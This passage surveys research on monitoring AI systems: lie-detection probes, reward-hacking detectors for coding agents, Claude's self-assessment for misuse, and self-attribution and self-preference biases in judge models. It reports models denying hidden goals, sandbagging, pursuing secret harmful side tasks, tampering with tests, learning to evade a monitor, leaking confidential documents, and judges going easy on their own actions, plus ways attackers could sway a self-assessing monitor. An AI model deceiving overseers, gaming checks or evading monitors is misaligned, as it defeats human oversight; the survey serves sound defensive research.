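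A probe for lies also has little to detect in a model that does harm while believing it is right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B whose behavior was equally hostile. The probe detected 96% of cases from the version that knew it was deceiving. Its detection rate for the version that believed it was right was low, close to the rate for an honest model.

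### Training on falsehoods a reader can check

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, avoids much of the labelling problem by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed, a reader can label the statement without knowing the model's intentions. The team collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them honest, from 28 kinds of setting. The probes read activations from six layers, and the most complex probe was a small neural network.

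The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that the text doesn't reveal. They asked eight fine-tuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whether they had a particular hidden goal. Each model denied the goal whether or not it had it. For one model, which steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, the most complex probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. The probe's median AUROC across the eight models was 0.908.

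A text encoder without information about a model's training could do no better than chance here. The team also got the information without reading activations, by asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. This method needed no trained probe and had a median AUROC of 0.913.

Bird Labs also shows how much context matters. The researchers had trained the model to behave normally with users of the free version. When the model told those users it did not have the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that context, so the denials may not be lies. If so, the probe is right not to flag them, but testing the model only as a free user would reveal nothing about its behaviour towards businesses.

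The probe had a similar problem with a model trained to do badly at maths, where its AUROC was 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

The team also monitored AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the team appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. At that threshold, a probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than Kimi K3 did.

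This comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the language models didn't receive the agent's system prompt, while the agent's activations can carry information from it. But a probe couldn't score well just by detecting the secret instructions, because steps before the side task began counted as harmless. The text monitors were prompted language models, so the result doesn't show how well a text encoder trained on the same transcripts would do.

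### A signal for cheating in coding agents

In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. The paper studied three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem as instructed.

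At such rates, false positives matter less than they do for weapons requests. If half of all attempts involve hacking, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 95%. But blocking every flagged attempt would stop most of the work. Goodfire proposes using the flags to find broken or impossible tasks and fix them before further training, or to pause an attempt in progress.

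To find the signal, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples. It averaged the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean(x on hacking examples) − mean(x on honest examples)

The product w·x measures how far new activations x point in the direction of the hacking examples. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's reasoning, and that the probes also work well on data outside their training set.

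Goodfire also searched ordinary web text for passages that produced a strong signal. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of in real use, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These results suggest that the signal represents a general idea of cheating, not a quirk of the synthetic code. But the model was not cheating in either case, so the signal also responds to cheating as a topic. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in deception probes. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* argues that a monitor for agents has to combine activation scores with the context of each decision.

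### What the finished code already reveals

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and text classifiers on the same attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The prompts permitted shortcuts, because the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. In some problems, the model could edit the test file as well as its own solution. GPT-5.4 labelled the attempts by looking for visible evidence in the final files, such as deleted tests or expected outputs written directly into the code. Human review of 305 labels confirmed 97% of them.

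The AUROC scores below are averages over problems, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising which problems invite cheating.

| Monitor | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| CodeBERT, a text encoder | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
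| Activation probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| Probes and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

A logistic regression on 22 features, such as whether the tests had changed, did almost as well as the activation probe, partly because the labels came from a judge that read the same files. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reaches a similar conclusion about hacks that can be verified from the output. It adds that the hacks models learn in training are mostly lazy and obvious. Hidden hacks, where a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared.

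Text monitors can also detect cheating that nobody prompted. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the research group METR, includes both prompted and unprompted cheating in its 10,919 agent transcripts. The best language model prompted as a monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking.

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the probe improved the combined score and, unlike checks of the finished files, could run before the code was complete. Its AUROC was already 0.949 with three-quarters of the last turn written.

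The choice of label mattered more than the choice of monitor. A developer might label only successful cheating as harmful, where the code passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, only 13% of shortcut attempts succeeded in this sense, so the rest were labeled harmless. Monitors trained on those labels ranked shortcut attempts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, mostly worse than chance. The same monitors scored at least 0.946 when trained to detect any attempt.

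The probes kept working when the prompt no longer permitted shortcuts, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so they weren't just detecting the permission. They did worse on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. Probes trained without examples of test tampering detected it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82. On a different set of programming problems, the probe in the table scored 0.634, while another design, which had done slightly worse in the original evaluation, scored 0.917.

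Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty whenever a monitor detected cheating, which rewards the model for evading the monitor. The model learned to evade a classifier based on word frequencies. The classifier's AUROC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned, appearing in 46% of those solutions. The shortcuts now contained few comments, which the classifier had apparently relied on. An activation probe that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. A text classifier using the 22 file features was harder to evade, and cheating stayed at 1.2% of passing solutions when it supplied the penalty.

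## Claude assessing its own conversations for misuse

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labels potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate.

Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse within those same conversations, which is the most direct form of self-monitoring. It writes its assessment as text, so it isn't a non-generative classifier. But the assessment takes so little compute that Anthropic can run it on every response, which is usually practical only with a small classifier.

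### A short question after each response

After each response, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation, such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), users see neither the instruction nor the assessment, and the system removes both before the conversation continues.

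In one example from that report, a user who claims to be running a security exercise asks for a script that encrypts a folder, and Claude writes it. The user then asks for the script to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers on the network, and Claude does so. In its assessment, Claude classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and assigns the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refuses the request but still gives the conversation a priority of 5. These assessments let reviewers distinguish attempted misuse from cases where Claude helped.

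Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work in which language models monitor themselves. In 2023, Zezhong Wang and colleagues published Self-Guard, which trains a model first to recognise harmful text and then to end each of its responses with a tag, "harmful" or "harmless". A simple filter shows or withholds the response based on the tag. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a monitor that reuses the deployed model's stored computations, so self-assessment needs little extra processing.

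Later that year, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write "confessions". After answering, the model reports on request whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so hiding a fault doesn't increase the reward. The model often admitted its misbehaviour, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Unlike confessions, self-assessment is mainly about what the user is trying to do.

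### The cost of reusing the cached conversation

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. Because the model works from left to right, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. The server stores them in a KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token.

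When Claude finishes a response, the conversation is already cached, so assessing it for misuse only requires Claude to process the instruction and write the assessment. A separate model has to process the whole conversation, often together with a long list of rules.

Claude's size isn't public, so this example uses Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Suppose a user sends a 4,500-token prompt and gets a 500-token response, and self-assessment adds a 40-token instruction and ten tokens of output. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For the probe, the example uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 377,000 operations per token.

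| Monitor | Tokens it processes | Operations | Share of the original computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on every layer | 5,000 | 1.9 billion | 0.0007% |
| Self-assessment | 50 | 2.7 trillion | 1% |
| Separate 4-billion-parameter model | 5,000 | 40 trillion | 15% |
| Same 27-billion-parameter model in a fresh context | 5,000 | 270 trillion | 100% |

Self-assessment needs about 1,400 times as much arithmetic as the probe here, but only a fifteenth as much as the small separate model. Its advantage over the small model depends on the length of the conversation. If the prompt and response totaled only 200 tokens, self-assessment would add 25% to the computation, more than the small model would. The table also leaves out the computation for looking up earlier tokens in the cache, which grows with the conversation.

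凤凰网 reports that in production the average assessment is about ten tokens long and adds less than 2% to compute. A one-sentence reason alone usually takes more than ten tokens, so Claude presumably writes much less about ordinary conversations. Another 凤凰网 article, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), contrasts this with separate safety models that can take up nearly a quarter of a system's compute. That is close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's first practical Constitutional Classifiers. Their latest version, which starts with a probe, adds only about 1%, so self-assessment doesn't clearly use less compute than the best alternative. Self-assessment does cover far more kinds of misuse, since the Constitutional Classifiers were built to detect misuse related to weapons.

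### Training Claude to report what it has done

The two Chinese reports also say that Anthropic gave its safety policies to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. For each rule, the training data paired real violations with harmless requests that are easy to mistake for them. 凤凰网's example pairs someone scanning a hospital's internal network with a student asking before an exam how a vulnerability works. Some requests were in other languages or in scrambled text.

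Many training conversations showed Claude complying with a harmful request. If every harmful example had ended in a refusal, Claude could have learned to flag whatever it had refused, and would then have missed the conversations where it had helped. But training on such conversations in the ordinary way would also teach Claude to comply. Anthropic therefore calculated the loss only on the assessment:

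L = −Σ log p(token_t | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the assessment

Claude processes the harmful response as context, but training gives it no reward for writing that response. The same weights still produce both the assessment and the response, so training on one can affect the other. A developer therefore has to check that the model doesn't start refusing less often.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. According to 凤凰网, the score was based on a valid format, the correct verdict, the category of harm, the subcategory, whether Claude had refused, and how close the priority was to the teacher's.

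After this training, Claude no longer needs the full policies in its input, which keeps the instruction short. Anthropic can still use the instruction to make exceptions, for instance by noting that a customer is authorised to look for vulnerabilities in a particular open-source system. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but continues to flag attacks on others.

### What the 78% measures

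Fable 5 caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high priority, again at a 1% false positive rate. High priority means a score of 7 or more, according to 凤凰网.

Both detection rates measure agreement with another model. Harm that neither model detects doesn't count as a miss, and harm that only Fable 5 detects counts as a false positive. Suppose the stronger classifier detects 80% of truly harmful conversations, and Fable 5 flags 78% of the ones it detects. Fable 5's true recall could then be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the remaining 20% it flags. The lower end is more likely, because Fable 5 learned its criteria from a stronger model and probably misses much of the same harm. 凤凰网 lists this inheritance among the method's weaknesses.

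The false positive rate is high for a monitor that runs on everything. If the stronger classifier would flag 10,000 of 10 million conversations, self-assessment would flag 7,800 of those and about 99,900 others. Only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. A commenter quoted by 凤凰网 also objected that 1% of Claude's traffic is a great many innocent people. Anthropic therefore needs the priority scores and some way of combining flags to decide which cases people should read.

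### Larger models and unfamiliar harms

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment keeps pace with the model, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. An external classifier stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it. Their evidence is recall at a 1% false positive rate for models of four sizes. The table's last column converts recall to d′, the rough measure of how well a judge separates harmful from harmless cases that was used to compare the BELLS-O judges.

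| Model size | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 16% | 1.3 |
| Small | 44% | 2.2 |
| Medium | 53% | 2.4 |
| Large | 96% | 4.1 |

The trend is strong, though it comes from only four models and the steps between them are uneven. The trend also shows that self-assessment is a poor choice for a company whose deployed model is small. Such a company would probably do better with a trained guard model like Qwen3Guard.

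These models differ in size, not generation. A new generation may assess conversations better but also be more useful to criminals, who may disguise their requests in new ways. Better scores on the same test conversations therefore wouldn't show whether detection is keeping up with misuse. Still, self-assessment avoids part of the problem in Ball and colleagues' proof because, like a probe on the response, it comes after Claude has had to decode a hidden request.

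Another argument for self-assessment is that it needs no separate training for each kind of harm. To test this, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and more than 90%, as 凤凰网 reports. An ordinary classifier would probably do much worse on a category it had never encountered. Claude had learned about fraud elsewhere in its training, so this isn't a test of harms new to the model. But it means Anthropic can detect a kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples of it.

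凤凰网 reports that about a third of the flags in production fell outside Anthropic's existing categories. Some of these were probably new kinds of misuse, and others may have been harmless conversations that seemed suspicious. Someone has to read them and decide whether a rule should apply.

Claude also has the whole conversation as context when it assesses itself, whereas the text encoders that Jeon and colleagues tested judged only the last question and answer. In the ransomware example, the first request could have come from someone protecting private files. The later requests make the purpose clear, and Claude has all of them in its cache when it writes the assessment.

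### Flagging quietly instead of blocking

Anthropic tested whether self-assessment could stop attackers as they worked. On 24 forbidden tasks, immediately blocking flagged conversations lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, or from 19 tasks to 13. A blocked attacker learns which message caused the problem and can reword it. When the system hid its flags from the attacker, Claude flagged 21 of the 24 test runs, according to 凤凰网. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

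Anthropic uses self-assessment to find users who break its rules, and leaves blocking to other safeguards. Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends the most serious cases to a human enforcement team. This suits misuse that goes on for days or weeks, such as fraud. It does little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because that person already has it by the time a reviewer opens the case. The method doesn't cover customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data.

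Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In the largest case in the Chinese reports, a single customer had more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate romance and investment scams. 凤凰网 also mentions attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models.

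凤凰网 reports that more than half of the offending organisations had not set off any other safeguard in the previous month. This is good evidence that self-assessment catches misuse the other safeguards miss. It doesn't show that Claude understands misuse better than the other monitors, because some of them look only for particular harms, such as weapons, and would not be expected to flag a scam.

Self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. An obvious way to do this is to take conversations that Claude flagged but a classifier missed, have people check them, and train the classifier on them. A company could do this even if it didn't trust Claude's verdicts enough to act on them.

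### The independence objection

A monitor should ideally fail in different cases from the model it monitors. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment loses this independence. A small moderation model may understand less, but it is isolated from the prompt that got the deployed model to comply. If a jailbreak has got past Claude's training, asking Claude to review the exchange assumes that brief reflection will undo the jailbreak's effect.

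The order of the text makes this worse. A judge in a fresh context gets its instructions first and processes the conversation in light of them. In self-assessment, the attacker's text comes first and the safety question comes last, so the attacker's text influences the keys and values of everything after it, including Claude's response and the question. Claude can still draw on the original request when it answers, but the attacker has written part of the conversation. An attacker who knows about the system can also plant an instruction to call the conversation harmless if anyone asks.

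The cache adds no hidden bias, because it normally follows entirely from the text. It can carry other information if someone alters the model's activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered a Qwen model's activations during the first turn of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could answer only from traces in the cache, because the alteration had ended and the earlier response was fixed. Without such alterations, any bias depends on whether the judge gets the text as its own conversation or as a document to assess.

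Some evidence suggests that a model can comply with a request and still assess it honestly. The models that Mariaccia and colleagues tested often did so, but they judged the prompt without the conversation that had led them to comply. The ransomware example is more relevant because Claude helped and then gave the conversation the highest priority, but it is one example that Anthropic chose.

The 24 test runs are more informative. If the 19 attacks that succeeded without blocking came from the same runs as the 21 flags, then at least 16 of those 19 were flagged. In that case, most of the attackers who got Claude's help failed to sway its assessment. They may not have been trying to, and people who now know about the system may do better.

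The 78% figure is less useful here because it includes requests that Claude refused. Suppose Claude refused 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 90% of those, but flagged only 30% of the ones it answered. Its overall recall would be 78%, even though it missed most of the conversations where it did harm. Separate recall figures for refused and answered requests would test the objection directly.

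According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that Claude tends to be lenient about work it has just done. Training on conversations where Claude complied should reduce this tendency, but it can't make Claude an independent judge. O’Shei expects companies to use self-assessment to catch subtle misuse over several turns, alongside fixed controls that the model can't get around by arguing. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers partly serve as such controls, although they too include a Claude model.

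The objection is strongest when the model itself is misbehaving. A model that deceives its user could also lie in its assessment, as 凤凰网 notes, and it would have the same reasons to do so. Self-assessment has caught Claude agents taking unauthorised actions, but these were probably mistakes or overeagerness, which a model has little reason to hide. An agent that had successfully hidden its actions would have rated the conversation harmless.

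## How models rate their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same actions in different contexts. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when it appeared in a new conversation as a document to assess. This tendency is called self-attribution bias.

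### One action in three formats

In the fresh-context format, a user's message contains the action, such as a proposed change to a program, and a request to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and the rating in a single response. In the next-turn format, the model produces the action first, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In Anthropic's self-assessment for misuse, the question also comes in the next turn. The same is true of OpenAI's confessions, according to Gabriel Wu, who works on them.

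The action is identical in every format, so its quality and style can't explain a difference in ratings. Khullar and colleagues also varied the source of the action. The model rated its own action in on-policy tests and an action from another source in off-policy tests. For off-policy tests in the next-turn format, the researchers inserted the action into the conversation as though the model had written it.

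For the code correctness task, the models tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that there would be enough bad fixes to detect. Each project's tests showed whether a fix worked, and the models rated the fixes for correctness on a ten-point scale.

For the code risk task, the researchers planted comments in the program files. The comments seemed to come from the project's maintainers and asked for unsafe code, such as database queries open to attack. The researchers kept only the cases where the model followed the comment, so every patch contained a vulnerability. The models then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.

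The computer-use tasks came in two sets. The first had 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails and the rest about things like malware pop-ups and legitimate notifications. The actions in this set were off-policy, meaning that the models rating them had not taken them. In the second set, a model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Here the models rated their own actions.

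### Lower ratings of risk, higher ratings of bad code

In the code correctness task, AUROC measures how often a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, so the judge misranked about one pair in a hundred. It fell to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn, which means the judge misranked about eight and eleven pairs in a hundred. These figures appear to be for GPT-5 rating its own patches.

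AUROC dropped mainly because the ratings of broken patches rose much more than those of working patches, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. If every rating had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed and a higher threshold would have fixed the problem.

In one code risk setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted comment. A fivefold rise could take approvals from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so this ratio doesn't show how many vulnerable patches would get through.

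Some individual ratings reversed. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak of confidential documents a risk of 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop paper on the bias, reported that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they rated it in isolation.

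Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating code risk and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias shrank with longer reasoning, perhaps because the rating then followed less directly from the action.

Telling the judge, the model rating a patch, who had written it also had little effect. The researchers presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and either told the judge that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another. Where the patch appeared in the conversation affected the ratings much more than the stated author did. This test doesn't show whether a disclaimer such as "another model wrote this" would help inside the original conversation.

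*Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, describes a test of favouritism that covers only stated authorship. Anthropic told its models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether the rating rose. The bias was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism. The low figures are reassuring about judges in a fresh context, but they are weak evidence about follow-up questions.

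The bias does not appear in every model and task. When the researchers attributed ready-made essays on ethical dilemmas to the judge, seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful on average. Gemma 3 27B had the largest increase, at 2.4 points. These tests were off-policy, which makes a large difference to the results.

### Why tests on other models' outputs hide the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, many of them written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn formats, even though the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that neither format does harm.

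This comparison changes which model is judging as well as whether it wrote the work, so part of the gap could be a difference between GPT-5 and Claude. Khullar and colleagues therefore also had many pairs of models rate each other's work. Ratings generally shifted most when a model judged its own output. The discussion in the blog version of *Self-Attribution Bias* reports that models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. A model can therefore rate its patch too generously in the conversation where it wrote it, even if it judges the same patch fairly in a new one.

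The cause is unknown, and the researchers leave it to future work. One commenter on the post asked whether merely having the text in the conversation twice could raise the rating. A test with multiple-choice questions provides some evidence against this. The models rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. The chosen option's rating rose the most. The researchers compare the effect to commitment bias in people, who tend to defend a decision because they made it.

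The absolute scores call for some caution, because an AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for predicting whether a patch will pass tests. Wu also noticed that nearly all the judges rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and wondered how informative the ratings were. These concerns don't explain the change between formats, which is the main result.

A company risks using a threshold that no longer fits when a model rates its own work. Suppose a monitor rejects any patch rated below 5.5. In a test where the model rates another model's patches, broken patches average 3 and working ones average 8, and the ratings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. In use, the model rates its own patches, and the averages rise to 5.2 for broken patches and 8.2 for working ones.

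| | Off-policy test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Broken patches rejected | 95% | 58% |
| Working patches rejected | 4.8% | 3.6% |

The two AUROC values are real, and the other numbers are invented to match them. The miss rate rises from 5% to 42%, while the false positive rate falls slightly. Engineers who track only complaints about wrongly rejected patches would think the monitor was working better than expected.

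To choose a threshold for a follow-up question, a company needs the model's ratings of actions it has just taken and labels for those actions from an independent source. Software tests can supply the labels for code, but people usually have to read the conversations to label misuse.

A threshold may not transfer between models either. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models audit their own unjustified guesses about users and compared the rates they reported with an outside judge's. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but the judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, and the judge put it at 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, with an uncertainty interval from −0.90 to slightly above zero. The mismatch probably arises because some models label their own guesses more strictly than others, so a self-reported rate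 reflects strictness as much as behaviour.

### The remedy and its price

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a rating. They also advise developers who keep using follow-up questions against relying mainly on off-policy tests. According to the blog post, OpenAI's work on confessions avoids that mistake because it tests models on their own behaviour.

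Judging in a fresh context takes more computation than self-assessment because the judge can't reuse the cached conversation. In the earlier example with a 5,000-token exchange, it took about 100 times as much. A company could still run the fresh-context judge on a small random sample. Sampling one conversation in a hundred would roughly double the computation compared with self-assessment alone, and would show how often the two verdicts differ.

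The study used simple tasks and prompts. It didn't cover long sessions in which an agent takes many steps, or the effect of shortening a long transcript to save space. It included few natural examples of severely harmful actions. In the same-turn tests, the models had written the actions without being asked to rate them, which may have made the measured bias smaller than it would be in practice.

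Researchers who study deceptive AI worry that a model might deliberately cover for copies of itself. Self-attribution bias also makes a monitor lenient toward its own model, but without any such intention. Khullar and colleagues point out that this leniency is therefore not decisive evidence of collusion, and that a monitor can still be unreliable when collusion has been ruled out.

### Preference for a model's own text and its relatives' text

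Self-preference affects which of several different texts a judge favours, while self-attribution bias changes the rating of a single text depending on its place in the conversation. Moving the text to a fresh context removes self-attribution bias but may not remove self-preference.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made self-preference widely known. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles and tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' self-preference increased along with their recognition accuracy.

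Later work suggests that much of the measured preference was ordinary uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally inferior answer to the same question:

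self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another's inferior answer)

On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of the vote, but only 4.9 percentage points remained after correcting for uncertainty. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 percentage points remained. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

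A judge can also favour its relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models to 596 prompts. Three people rated each response, and then all nine models rated it too. The researchers fitted a formula that, slightly simplified, is

judge's score = a + b·h + γ·own + λ·family

Here h is the average human rating. The term "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The constants a and b allow for judges that are stricter or less sensitive than people, so γ and λ measure only the extra credit a judge gives to its own responses or those of related models.

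The Claude and GPT judges favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B rated its own responses more harshly than others'. The self-bias was about 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A shift that small can reorder a ranking of good models, but in a safety monitor it would change the verdict only for responses very close to the threshold. The study excluded potentially harmful prompts, so the bias could be larger or smaller in judgments of harm.

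A judge model isn't always biased towards text from its own model family. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with a DeepSeek judge on text from a smaller Qwen model. On one identification task, the Qwen judge scored 0.840 and the DeepSeek judge 0.857, and their scores on the other tasks were similarly close.

### Mistakes that models share

A judge with no favouritism can still overrate a model that makes the same mistakes as the judge. If both make the same error about which chemicals are dangerous, the judge will pass a response containing that error.

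*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity with a score called CAPA, which has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), but uses the models' probabilities.

The observed agreement, P, is found by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question, adding up the products, and averaging these sums over all questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of questions. An observed agreement of 75% gives a CAPA of 0.28.

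The researchers then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

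Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

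With the other measured characteristics held constant, sharing a developer added only 2.2 percentage points to the overlap on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points on the second. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes some of the overlap but leaves most of it.

Classifiers that write no text can share these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two such classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

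As a result, cascades from a classifier to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Anthropic's probe and Haiku classifier, by contrast, made different enough mistakes that combining them stopped more attacks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human ratings of quality, and unwritten rating conventions may have led all the judges to make the same mistakes.

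### Whether the bias affects self-assessment for misuse

Khullar and colleagues warn against combining the next-turn format with a reused cache, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. But the models in their study judged what they had done, while Claude mainly has to judge what the user wanted.

Claude's judgment of a request can differ from its judgment of its own response. If Claude refuses a request for ransomware, it can call the request harmful without finding fault in its response. If it has written the ransomware, calling the request harmful implies that it should have refused. Self-attribution bias would therefore probably matter most in conversations where Claude helped, which are also the ones where failing to flag harm is worst.

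Some monitors rate only the user's request or only the assistant's action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instructs the judge to rate the assistant's own action and not the content of the requests it received, which is closer to what Khullar and colleagues tested. Their code risk task is also the nearest match to misuse, because a comment planted by someone else had led the model to do harm. Even in that task, the rating covered the patch and not the person who planted the comment.

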